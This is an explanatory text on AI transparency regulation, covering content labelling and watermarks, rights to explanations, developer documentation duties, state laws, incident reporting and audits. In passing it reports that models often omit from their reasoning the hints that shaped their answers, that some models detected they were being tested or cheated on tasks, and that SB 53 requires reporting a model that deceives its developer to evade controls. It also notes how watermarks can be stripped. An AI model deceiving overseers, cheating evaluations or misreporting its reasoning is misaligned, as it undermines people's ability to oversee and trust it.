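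Labels show where content came from, and the code states that they are not meant to tell people whether to trust it. Viewers who judged truth by the label could reject an accurate AI reconstruction of a plane crash and believe a staged photograph. Visible labels are also easy to remove, since anyone can crop an icon out of a picture or cut the disclaimer from the start of a recording.

### Metadata and watermarks

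The provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must also mark its output in a way that software can read, and provide a tool for detecting the mark. Systems already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking requirement. The extension covered nothing else, so an older chatbot that also makes pictures has had to give users a notice since August. The marking requirement took effect for these older systems in December as planned, according to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, although the EU has not finished its common technical standards for marking.

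AI-written summaries of reports need a mark, but spelling corrections, translations and computer code do not. The code of practice requires two kinds of mark for most files because neither is good enough alone.

One method is signed metadata, a note stored in the file that records that the content is AI-made. The system calculates a fingerprint of the content, a short number that changes if the content is altered, and signs both the fingerprint and the note with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, believes that C2PA is the only existing technology that meets the code's description.

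The signature exposes tampering, but it can't stop anyone from deleting the note. A screenshot is a new file without the old metadata, and a website may discard metadata when somebody uploads a picture. Text copied out of a chat window has no file to hold a note.

The other kind of mark is a watermark, which is part of the content itself. In a picture, it can be a set of pixel changes too small to see. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known method for text. Before the model picks each token, a secret rule divides its vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves, with a different division each time. The system then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but a detector that knows the rule can count the green tokens.

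Unwatermarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, give or take 7. Suppose a watermarked passage contains 130, or 65%. Unwatermarked text would reach that number by chance about once in 75,000 passages. In a passage of 40 tokens, the same 65% is 26 green tokens, which unwatermarked text reaches about once in 25 passages. The code of practice exempts text below 200 tokens for this reason, and warns that watermarks may be less reliable in text of ordinary length than in very long text.

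A watermark survives a screenshot much better than metadata does, but people can still remove it. Paraphrasing a text or translating it into another language and back replaces many of the chosen tokens. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the step that favours green tokens. Under the code, companies should test their marks against cropping, compression, paraphrasing, printing and rescanning, and deliberate attacks. An attacker could, for example, copy a watermark onto a real video so that people dismiss the video as fake.

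### When a detector is wrong

Companies that follow the code must measure how often their detectors make mistakes, but the code sets no maximum error rate. Until there are recognised benchmarks, each company uses its own tests. As with a monitor for deception, if AI-made content is rare, many of the items flagged as AI-made can be wrongly flagged even at a low error rate. The table assumes a detector that checks 1,000 items and catches 90% of the AI-made ones.

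| AI-made items | False-flag rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 100 | 5% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | about 10 | 52% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 student essays are AI-made and a detector catches 90 of them. If it also flags 1% of the human-written essays, 9 of its 99 flags are wrong. If it flags 5% of them, 45 of its 135 flags are wrong, so a teacher who punished every flagged student would be wrong a third of the time. If only 10 of the 1,000 essays were AI-made and the detector still caught 90% of them, even the 1% rate would flag slightly more innocent students than guilty ones. A company should therefore report false flags and missed items separately, and a regulator should work out what they mean for a realistic mix of content.

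A detector that looks for a known watermark can have a false-flag rate far below 1%, as the 200-token example shows. No such calculation exists for "forensic" detectors, which look for traces of AI in unmarked content. The code makes them optional because they were not mature enough to meet the Act's requirements when the code was published. Companies may let only verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers, see forensic results and use watermark detectors for ordinary text. That will spare some students a false accusation, but it also means the public often can't check a suspicious text.

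A result of "no mark found" is weak evidence that a person made something. Each company's detector generally checks for that company's marks, so a fact-checker has to try one after another. Companies that have signed the code must make their detectors work together in some way by 2 February 2027. The European Commission (2026) reports that 103 organisations had signed the part on marking by 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Midjourney and DeepSeek were not among them. If they offer generative systems in the EU, the law still applies to them, and they must show in some other way that their marks work.

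### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act and China's labelling measures address the same problem but assign the duties differently. A 2025 amendment moved the California law's start date to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50, and extended the law to platforms and camera makers. China's measures have applied since 1 September 2025.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
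| Content | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes |
| Visible label | Deployer must label deepfakes and some text | Large provider must offer users the option | Provider must label content that could confuse or mislead the public |
| Hidden mark | Required | Required of large providers | Required in metadata; watermarks encouraged |
| Public detector | Required | Required of large providers | Not the main tool |
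| Platforms | No labelling duty under Article 50 if they only host | Large ones must show provenance data from January 2027 | Must check for marks and add labels |

California's law covers only providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users, and it does not cover text. Users can choose whether to add its visible label, so the label does little about those who want to deceive. But the law's rules for platforms address a weakness in Article 50, since provenance data is of little use if the website hosting a picture removes it. From January 2027, large platforms must look for standard provenance data, tell users what they find, and not knowingly remove it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must also let buyers attach such data to real photographs, so that photographers can show where a picture came from.

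China gives platforms the most work. They must label a file as AI-made if its metadata identify it as such, as possibly AI-made if there is no such metadata but the user declares it, and as suspected AI-made if the platform has only detected traces of AI. These distinctions are sensible because they show readers how strong the evidence is. But the rules also require platforms to inspect everything people post, and a government could use that power for other purposes. Chinese providers may supply content without a visible label to a user who asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but they must keep records for at least six months.

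### Whether labels change what people believe

People notice AI labels, and the labels often make them more doubtful. *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested several labels on social media posts in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Every label reduced belief in the post's claim. Labels that only said AI had made the content had little effect on whether people intended to share or otherwise engage with it, so lawmakers can't count on them to slow the spread of fakes.

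Labels can also make people doubt accurate content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Readers tended to assume that AI had written the whole article without supervision. This is a good reason for deployers to say whether AI generated the content or only modified it, as the EU's code encourages. The experiment also gives publishers a reason to use the exception for reviewed text, since a label would reduce readers' trust in them even when the article is accurate.

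Labels do less against persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. The researchers told some readers that an AI had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The arguments moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw one believed it. The readers were not necessarily irrational, since an argument's quality doesn't depend on whether a machine wrote it. But this makes labels a poor defence against campaigns that use AI to mass-produce persuasive messages.

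People can be influenced by a video even after being warned that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments, each with fewer than 300 people, in which participants watched a deepfake of somebody confessing to wrongdoing. Many were still influenced by the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including some who had believed the warning. Labelling such a video therefore protects the person shown in it less than taking it down would.

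Labelling some content may also make unlabelled content look more trustworthy. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found this with fact-checkers' warnings. In its first experiment, with 5,271 people, warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. A second experiment, with 1,568 people, removed the effect by also marking some true headlines as verified. These warnings were about falsehood, not AI, so AI labels could have a weaker effect. The risk remains because honest companies will label their deepfakes and fraudsters won't. If readers learn to expect a label on every fake, they will be more likely to believe the fraudsters' unlabelled ones.

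All of these experiments measured reactions over minutes, mostly in online surveys, so they can't show how people react after seeing thousands of labels, when many may stop noticing them. In its guidelines, the Commission warns of this "banner blindness" and asks companies to fit notices to the context.

### The right to reasons

Notices and labels are for everyone who encounters a system or its output, whereas an organisation that makes a decision has to give its reasons only to the person affected, usually after that person asks.

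In the EU, the main right comes from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means, such as refusing them credit. The company normally has a month to reply. People can use the reply to find wrong data, ask for a human to intervene, or contest the decision, which are also rights under the GDPR.

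The EU's Court of Justice has made it harder for companies to avoid this duty by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, it held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. But if an employee really weighs the evidence, the decision falls outside this part of the GDPR, even if the machine had some influence.

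In February 2025, the Court ruled on what the information must contain. The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated the customer a poor risk. The customer asked the credit agency how it had reached that result. The Court held that the agency must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, in a form the customer can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation meets that standard. It may be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

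The agency also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't bypass that decision with a blanket rule protecting trade secrets.

Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of the gap left by the GDPR because it also covers decisions that aren't purely automated. It applies to significant decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and public benefits, if the affected person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the "main elements of the decision". The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Since the high-risk duties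 for these uses start on 2 December 2027, a company that gets a request before then may argue it doesn't have to answer yet.

### Choosing a flattering explanation

A company that explains its decisions often has an interest in which explanation it gives. A lender wants one that is hard to challenge, while a rejected applicant wants to know whether there are grounds for a challenge. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that the usual methods for explaining a complex model after the fact fail when interests conflict in this way. Different methods give different explanations of the same decision, each method has settings that somebody must choose, and there is no correct explanation to compare the results with. The lender can therefore pick the explanation it likes best without stating anything false.

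The problem appears even with a formula simple enough to read. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 50, and calculates the score as

score = income in thousands of euros + 3 × years at current address + postcode adjustment

An applicant gets 40 points for an income of €40,000 and 12 for four years at the same address, but loses 8 for their postcode. Their score is 44, which is 6 short of the 50 needed for a loan. The lender can truthfully tell them that they would have got the loan with €6,000 more income, with two more years at the same address, or with a postcode that lost them only 2 points. Only the postcode explanation would lead an applicant to suspect discrimination, and the lender has no reason to choose it.

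Another common method measures how many points each factor adds or subtracts compared with a reference group. If the average postcode adjustment among all applicants is −2, this applicant's adjustment of −8 lowered their score by 6 points compared with the average, which is exactly the amount they were short. If the lender compares the applicant only with people from the same postcode, everyone's adjustment is −8 and the postcode's contribution is zero. Both figures are correct. An expert who saw the calculation for this formula could tell that the lender had chosen the comparison for its result, but they might not be able to with a complex model.

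The Court's phrase "actually applied" rules out an invented explanation, but a lender could still argue that a carefully selected one meets the standard. Lawmakers could reduce the lender's choice by fixing the method and the reference group in advance for each kind of decision. They could also let the applicant choose a few facts to change, and require the lender to rerun the model and report the results. In the example, an applicant who asked about their postcode would learn that it mattered. Lenders would object that people could ask enough of these questions to work out the scoring system and cheat it. That is a reason to limit the number of questions, but not to refuse them all.

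### What a deployer can truthfully say about a generative model

A credit model at least has a fixed list of inputs. Suppose an employer instead gives a large language model 200 job applications, asks it to summarise each one and recommend whom to interview, and leaves the final choice to a manager. A rejected applicant then asks why they were not chosen.

The employer can describe what it did, provided that it kept records. It can tell the applicant:

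- which system and version it used, and what instructions it gave the model
- which documents the model received, and what it wrote about the applicant
- what the manager did with the recommendation, and which criteria the manager applied

The employer also has to describe the manager's role honestly. If the manager followed 198 of the 200 recommendations and spent a few seconds on each, the employer shouldn't write that a person made the decision with some help from software.

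The employer shouldn't present the model's own account of its reasons as the real ones. A model that recommends against an applicant can also generate an explanation, but that explanation may not describe what influenced the recommendation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions, then measured how often models mentioned the hint in their written reasoning when it had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are old by now and newer ones may mention such influences more often, but an employer would need evidence about the model it used.

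The employer can, however, test whether a particular fact mattered. Suppose the applicant thinks that a two-year career break counted against them. A language model may give different answers to the same request, so the employer can run the application 100 times as it was and 100 times with the break removed. If the model recommends an interview in 40 runs with the break and 70 without it, the break lowered the chance of a recommendation by about 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13. The test requires the same version of the model and the same instructions as the original decision, so the employer needs to keep access to both in case of a complaint.

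An employer can make all of this easier by requiring the model to give a reason that a person can check. For example, the model might report that an applicant's driving licence has expired. The manager looks at the licence, confirms this, and rejects the applicant because the job involves driving. The employer can then give the expired licence as the reason, and the applicant can dispute it by producing a valid one. The employer should still disclose that a model read the application, and should check that the model looked for expired licences in every application.

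Sometimes there is no such reason, and the applicant lost only because the model ranked other people higher. The employer can then truthfully report the ranking, the instructions and the results of any tests, but it can't fully explain the ranking, because nobody can. If a law entitles the applicant to more than that, the employer should not use the model to make the decision.

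## Requiring documents from the developer

An employer that screens job applications with a language model can record the instructions it gave the model, but it relies on the developer to document and share what data went into the model and which failures testers saw before release. Regulators and the public also rely on the developer for this information, so lawmakers have put much of their effort into deciding what the developer's documents must contain.

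### What a developer can write down

A developer can document a model without understanding its internals, because most of the useful facts concern what people did and what they saw.

| Subject | What the developer can record | What it usually can't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where it came from, when, under what licence, and what the developer removed | Which texts led to a particular answer |
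| Training | Methods, dates, estimated compute, main design choices | Why training produced a particular behaviour |
| Intended uses | The tasks it designed and tested the model for, and the uses it forbids | What else people will manage to do with the model |
| Tests | The version tested, the method, and all the results | How the model will behave in situations unlike the tests |
| Known failures | What went wrong, how often, and under what conditions | The cause, in many cases |
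| Safeguards | Filters, further training, monitoring, and the attacks that got past them | Whether a new attack will succeed |
| Decisions | Who approved the release, on what evidence, and who disagreed | Very little, since people made the decisions |

The record of decisions is easy to overlook. Suppose testers find that a model gives useful help with 12 of 50 questions about making a toxin. The head of safety recommends a delay, but the chief executive releases the model a week later with a new filter. A regulator can use the record to judge whether the release was reasonable without knowing anything about the weights. If the company kept no record, it could later claim that its managers never knew about the problem.

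### The EU's documents and who sees them

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare four documents. Developers of models with systemic risk must put more in their technical file and have further duties under Article 55. Annexes XI and XII list the required fields.

| Document | Main fields | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file (Annex XI) | Intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, training methods and reasons for the main design choices, data sources and filtering, compute, energy use, test results | The AI Office and national authorities, if they ask |
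| Extra fields for systemic risk (Annex XI) | Test methods and criteria, attempts to make the model misbehave, further training to correct it, how the system's parts fit together | The same authorities, if they ask |
| Information for downstream providers (Annex XII) | Intended tasks, permitted uses, architecture, input and output formats, instructions for integration, type and origin of the data | Companies that build products on the model |
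| Copyright policy | How the developer finds and respects owners' refusals to let it use their work | The Act does not require publication |
| Training-content summary | Main sources of data, in a set format | Everyone |

Developers who publish their weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare the technical file or the information for downstream providers, unless the model has systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary.

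The Commission published the template for the summary in July 2025. In it, a developer gives the size of its training data in broad bands. The top band for text is anything over 10 trillion tokens, so models trained on 15 trillion and 40 trillion tokens get the same entry. The developer also names the main public datasets, states whether it used licensed data, user data or text written by other models, and describes how it handled copyright holders' opt-outs and illegal content. It lists the top 10% of the internet domains it collected from, ranked by the amount taken from each. A developer that collected from 20 million domains would list 2 million and omit 18 million, including most personal websites.

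Developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. Its transparency chapter turns the annexes into a form and marks which entries go to authorities and which to downstream companies. Developers that sign the code agree to answer a downstream company's request within 14 days in normal circumstances, and to keep each version of the form for ten years after the model's release.

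The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer writes a framework that sets out which risks it will assess, what level of risk it will accept and who is responsible. For each model, it then writes a report that applies the framework and gives test results and the reasons for concluding that the model is safe enough to release. The AI Office normally receives this report by the time the model goes on sale. The developer publishes a summary of the report only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. When the code appeared, Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the Act still binds both companies.

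### State laws in America

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026), requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must cover, among other things, how they measure dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of using models in-house. A developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). A developer that ignores its own framework therefore breaks the law, unlike a user of toxic chemicals in Massachusetts that ignores its plan.

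SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report no later than the release of each new frontier model. All covered developers must state the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular, non-public summaries of the risks from using models in-house.

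New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed a third law in mid-2026, which KPMG (2026) describes as based on the other two. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements, except that Illinois also requires an outside audit. A developer can probably write one framework for all three states.

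California's AB 2013 addresses training data rather than catastrophic risk, and it covers generative AI systems of every size that the public can use. Since January 2026, developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) counts 12 topics that the summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the data, its amount and type, when the developer collected it, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out that the law doesn't define "high-level".

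Congress could override, or preempt, these laws, but it had not done so by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes attempts to override them without a statute. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

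The bills in Congress would go further. A House draft in June proposed preempting state laws for three years, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September would have overridden state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

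The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal mainly with risk transparency and incident reporting, and the Illinois law also requires outside audits. AB 2013's summary of training data doesn't clearly fall under any of the three. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's two sponsors now wants "floor preemption", which would leave state laws in place where they protect people more than the federal law does. For now, developers still have to comply with the state laws.

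### Drafting backwards from a purpose

AB 2013's main sponsor wanted consumers to be able to compare AI systems and decide whether to trust them, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. That purpose stayed the same, but legislators reduced the information needed to achieve it, replacing an early draft's requirement for a description of the data with one for a high-level summary. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the change to opponents' arguments that details would help competitors and that key terms were vague. Legislators responded by loosening the requirements, for example by letting developers give the number of data points as a range.

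Shen and colleagues call the mismatch between a law's goals and the fields it requires a "specification gap". To help close it, they sort disclosures about data into five levels and work out the lowest level that would serve each goal. The table lists each level with an example.

| Level | What the developer provides | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, dataset information | Types, sources, size and cleaning of the data | Did the developer train on personal information? |
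| 1b, supply chain | How it got the data, licences, suppliers, pay of data workers | Did the developer pay for the news articles it used? |
| 2a, membership access | An answer about whether one item is in the data | Did the developer use my book? |
| 2b, subset access | Samples or parts of the data | Do the medical records include enough older women? |
| 2c, full access | All of the data | The same, for groups too rare to appear in a sample |

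A drafter can start by identifying who will use the information and what decision they have to make, then work out which facts could change that decision and choose the least revealing disclosure that contains them. The drafter should also ask how anyone would find out if the disclosure were false. If nobody could, the rule also needs to give someone access to the evidence.

Suppose lawmakers want to protect the people who label data, some of whom spend their days reading violent or abusive text. A labour inspector would need the names of the suppliers, the rates of pay and the kind of material the workers handle, rather than a count of data points. These details are all level 1b, so the developer could provide them without showing anyone the data.

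Working backwards from the goal can also show that a disclosure about data is the wrong requirement. Lawmakers often ask for representative data because they want the model to treat people fairly. Shen and colleagues point out that representative data is not necessary for this, because a developer can give more weight to under-represented groups during training, and not sufficient, because a developer can introduce a bias at a later stage. If the goal is fair treatment, the law should require test results showing how the model treats different groups.

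### When an author asks about a book

A novelist can read a developer's EU and California summaries and still not know whether the developer trained on their book. Both summaries might mention "publicly available text" or name a large collection of books. At best, the novelist learns that the developer used a source that may have included the book.

Asking the chatbot to recite the book also doesn't establish whether the model was trained on it. A model may have learned from a text without being able to reproduce it on request, and Shen and colleagues cite research in which language models completed passages word for word although those passages were not in their training data. The author needs somebody to search the data itself, which is level 2a. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires developers to offer this. In the United States, authors have obtained it through a lawsuit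 in which a court let them inspect OpenAI's training data.

A law could require developers to run a search service instead. The author would submit the text, and the developer's software would look for matching passages of, say, 50 consecutive words. A novel of 90,000 words contains 89,951 such passages, counting overlaps. If the dataset held the whole novel, nearly all of them would match. If it held only a review that quoted 60 words, 11 would match. A plain yes or no would hide that difference, so the service should report how many passages matched and where the matching text came from.

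The search would miss a translation or a close paraphrase, because neither shares long runs of words with the original. It would have to cover both the data the developer collected and the data that remained after cleaning. Otherwise, a developer could delete its copy of a book after training and truthfully report no match. The author would also have to trust the developer's software, unless a court or regulator could run the same search on the original data. Developers are likely to resist, since a match could become evidence against them in a copyright case. But a law meant to help authors enforce their rights has to give them some kind of search like this.

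### Reports after an incident

A safety report describes what the developer knew when writing it. Incident reporting rules also require the developer to report when something goes wrong. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets deadlines in days. The table's deadlines for the Illinois bill come from Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*.

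| Rule | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days |
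| California, SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Possible imminent risk of death or serious harm | 24 hours |

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. If a thief copies a model's weights on 1 March and the developer discovers this on 10 March, the developer has until 15 March to report the theft under the EU code. Under SB 53, the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer might not have to report it. SB 53 also covers some cases in which nobody has been hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher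 risk of catastrophe.

The time limits generally run from when the developer learns of the incident. This is fair, since developers can't report incidents they don't know about, but it gives a careless developer more time than a watchful one. A duty to report therefore works better with a duty to monitor, so that developers can't avoid reporting incidents by failing to look for them.

The developer of an opaque model may understand what happened in an incident long before it understands why, if it ever does. SB 53 requires little in an incident report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved in-house use. Under the EU code, the developer sends the basic facts first, updates the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This is sensible, because a company forced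 to name a cause within days would have to guess. The developer should be allowed to conclude in the final report that the cause is unknown, provided that it lists what the investigators tried.

### How complete the documents are

The best-known measure of what developers disclose is Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on the information they make public. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the latest edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall is probably due to questions and companies added to the index, so it doesn't prove that the same firms became more secretive.

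Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that these four companies averaged around five times as many points as the other nine on questions about how they built their models, including the data they used. A likely reason is that business customers ask for documents before they sign a contract, while most members of the public don't. The largest developers ranked in the middle. The index suggests that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

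The scores have limits. Seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports, and the Stanford team compiled the other six (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). A company that submits its own report may get credit for facts that outsiders would have missed. The index also measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true or the practice is good. The 2025 edition came out before SB 53 and AB 2013 took effect.

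AB 2013 has led developers to publish more documents, but not always more information. Shen and colleagues examined the early postings and judged that none was specific enough to protect anybody's personal data or copyright. OpenAI posted a short document listing public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted one brief statement for products ranging from advertising to YouTube, in which it conceded that its datasets "may include or reference" copyrighted material. Anthropic posted the most detailed document and tried to address every required topic.

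The law did get xAI to disclose some information about its training data. The company had shared none when Stanford scored it in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. It posted a limited summary on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued California over the law, the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reported.

Model cards, the shorter documents from which today's system cards developed, show a similar pattern. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 of them on Hugging Face and found that developers usually filled in the section on training, but most often left out environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Most of these models came from small teams, so the result may not apply to a large company's system card, which can run to hundreds of pages. But long documents can have gaps too. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test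 Overlap*, found that only nine of 30 developers gave adequate information on whether their test questions had also been in the training data. If they had, a high score might reflect memory rather than ability.

### How to spot a weak document

An entry gives almost no information about the model if every sentence could still be true with a competitor's name in place of the developer's. OpenAI's list of data sources, for example, would fit most large developers. The word "may" is another warning sign, because a company that "may" have used copyrighted books has avoided stating whether it did. A better form would make the developer answer "yes", "no" or "we don't know", and explain any "we don't know".

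Late publication is easy to check by comparing the document's date with the date people could first use the model. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The version number is also worth checking, since a developer may have tested an earlier version than the one it released.

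Missing test conditions are the hardest fault to notice, because a precise percentage looks complete. Suppose a system card reports that a model succeeded at 10% of hacking tasks. If testers gave it one attempt at each task, and each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who tried a task ten times would succeed about 65% of the time. The result also depends on whether the model had tools, whether its safeguards were on, and whether it detected that it was being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did.

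Empty fields in a report are also a problem because they can have several explanations. If one doesn't mention attempts to steal the model's weights, perhaps nobody tried, nobody looked, or the developer decided not to publish what it found. A law can require the developer to state which of these applies. This takes one sentence, and the regulator can use it to decide what to ask next.

### Trade secrets, security and tiered access

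Developers have two serious objections to publishing more. Competitors could copy methods that took years and a great deal of money to develop, and attackers could use details of a model's weaknesses.

xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013 is testing the argument about competitors. The company claims that the law forces it to give up trade secrets without compensation, violates its right to free speech, and is too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land reports that the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had argued in generalities. It had not shown that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual, and had acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap. On free speech, the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end, which was not enough to suspend the law. An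 appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and, according to Popular AI, had not published a decision ten days later. The duty to post summaries remains in force.

The judge also thought it implausible that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from facts about its data. Shen and colleagues could still be right that the actual postings give too little detail, since a law can require useful facts and still let companies answer vaguely. Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold whether a dataset contains personal information, because a competitor gains almost nothing from knowing. It is a much better reason to withhold the exact mix of sources or the rules for filtering them, which can affect how good a model is.

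Whether security justifies withholding information also has to be decided fact by fact. A developer can safely publish that testers got a model to explain how to make a dangerous chemical, how often this happened and whether the fault has been fixed. Publishing the prompt that worked would help others get the same explanation. But withholding everything would leave companies that deploy the model unaware that they need their own filters.

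Lawmakers usually respond with tiered access, which gives different people different amounts of detail. In this example, the public would get the finding, business customers would also get advice on which extra safeguards to use, and the regulator would get the prompt and the full test records. The AI Act does this with separate files for the public, downstream companies and authorities. Tiers may also help in American courts. According to PPC Land, the judge in xAI's case distinguished between requiring a company to address the public directly and requiring it to report to the government, and the strictest free-speech test is a risk mainly for the first kind of requirement.

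Tiered access works only if somebody in the inner tier reads the documents. An authority with few technical staff could collect thousands of pages and miss an important one, while the public assumed that an expert had checked. Regulators could reduce this risk by giving vetted researchers and journalists access under confidentiality rules. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for such intermediaries, since most consumers will never read a description of a training dataset.

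Companies may also claim secrecy too often. SB 53 lets a developer black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can then see that something is missing, and an investigator can later compare the published version with the full one.

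## Auditing a model that cannot be explained

Even a complete file contains only what the developer chose to test and write down. Finding out whether the file is accurate requires an audit, in which someone outside the team that built the model checks whether a stated claim or requirement holds. Auditors don't have to explain the model, but they need a claim precise enough to test and enough access to test it.

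### From a claim to a test

Suppose a developer claims that its model is "safe against fraud". An auditor can't test that, because it doesn't specify what counts as fraud or how people will use the model. They can test the claim that version 3.2, with its usual filters on, writes a usable scam email in response to fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests. The audit would then have seven steps:

1. State the claim, define a failure and decide how to score borderline cases.
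2. Fix the version of the model, its instructions, tools and filters, and take a fingerprint of the weights.
3. Agree on access, and on what the auditor may publish.
4. Choose the tests without showing them to the developer.
5. Run the tests and keep every result.
6. Report the result, how uncertain it is, and any access that the developer refused.
7. Test again when the developer changes the model or anything around it.

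The scoring rule should be set before the audit starts, because an auditor who chose it afterwards could choose between very different results. In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. eWeek (2026), a technology news site, reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher estimate is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

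Auditors can examine a company's process, a model's outputs or its internals. For the scam claim, a process audit would check whether staff ran the fraud tests that the company's safety framework promises, and what managers did with the results. An output audit would send the model requests for scam emails and count how many it fulfilled. An audit of the internals might include retraining a copy of the model on a few scam emails to see how quickly its safeguards disappear. A company can pass one of these audits and fail another. It might follow every procedure and still release a model that writes scams, or skip the tests and release one that doesn't.

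### What each kind of access can establish

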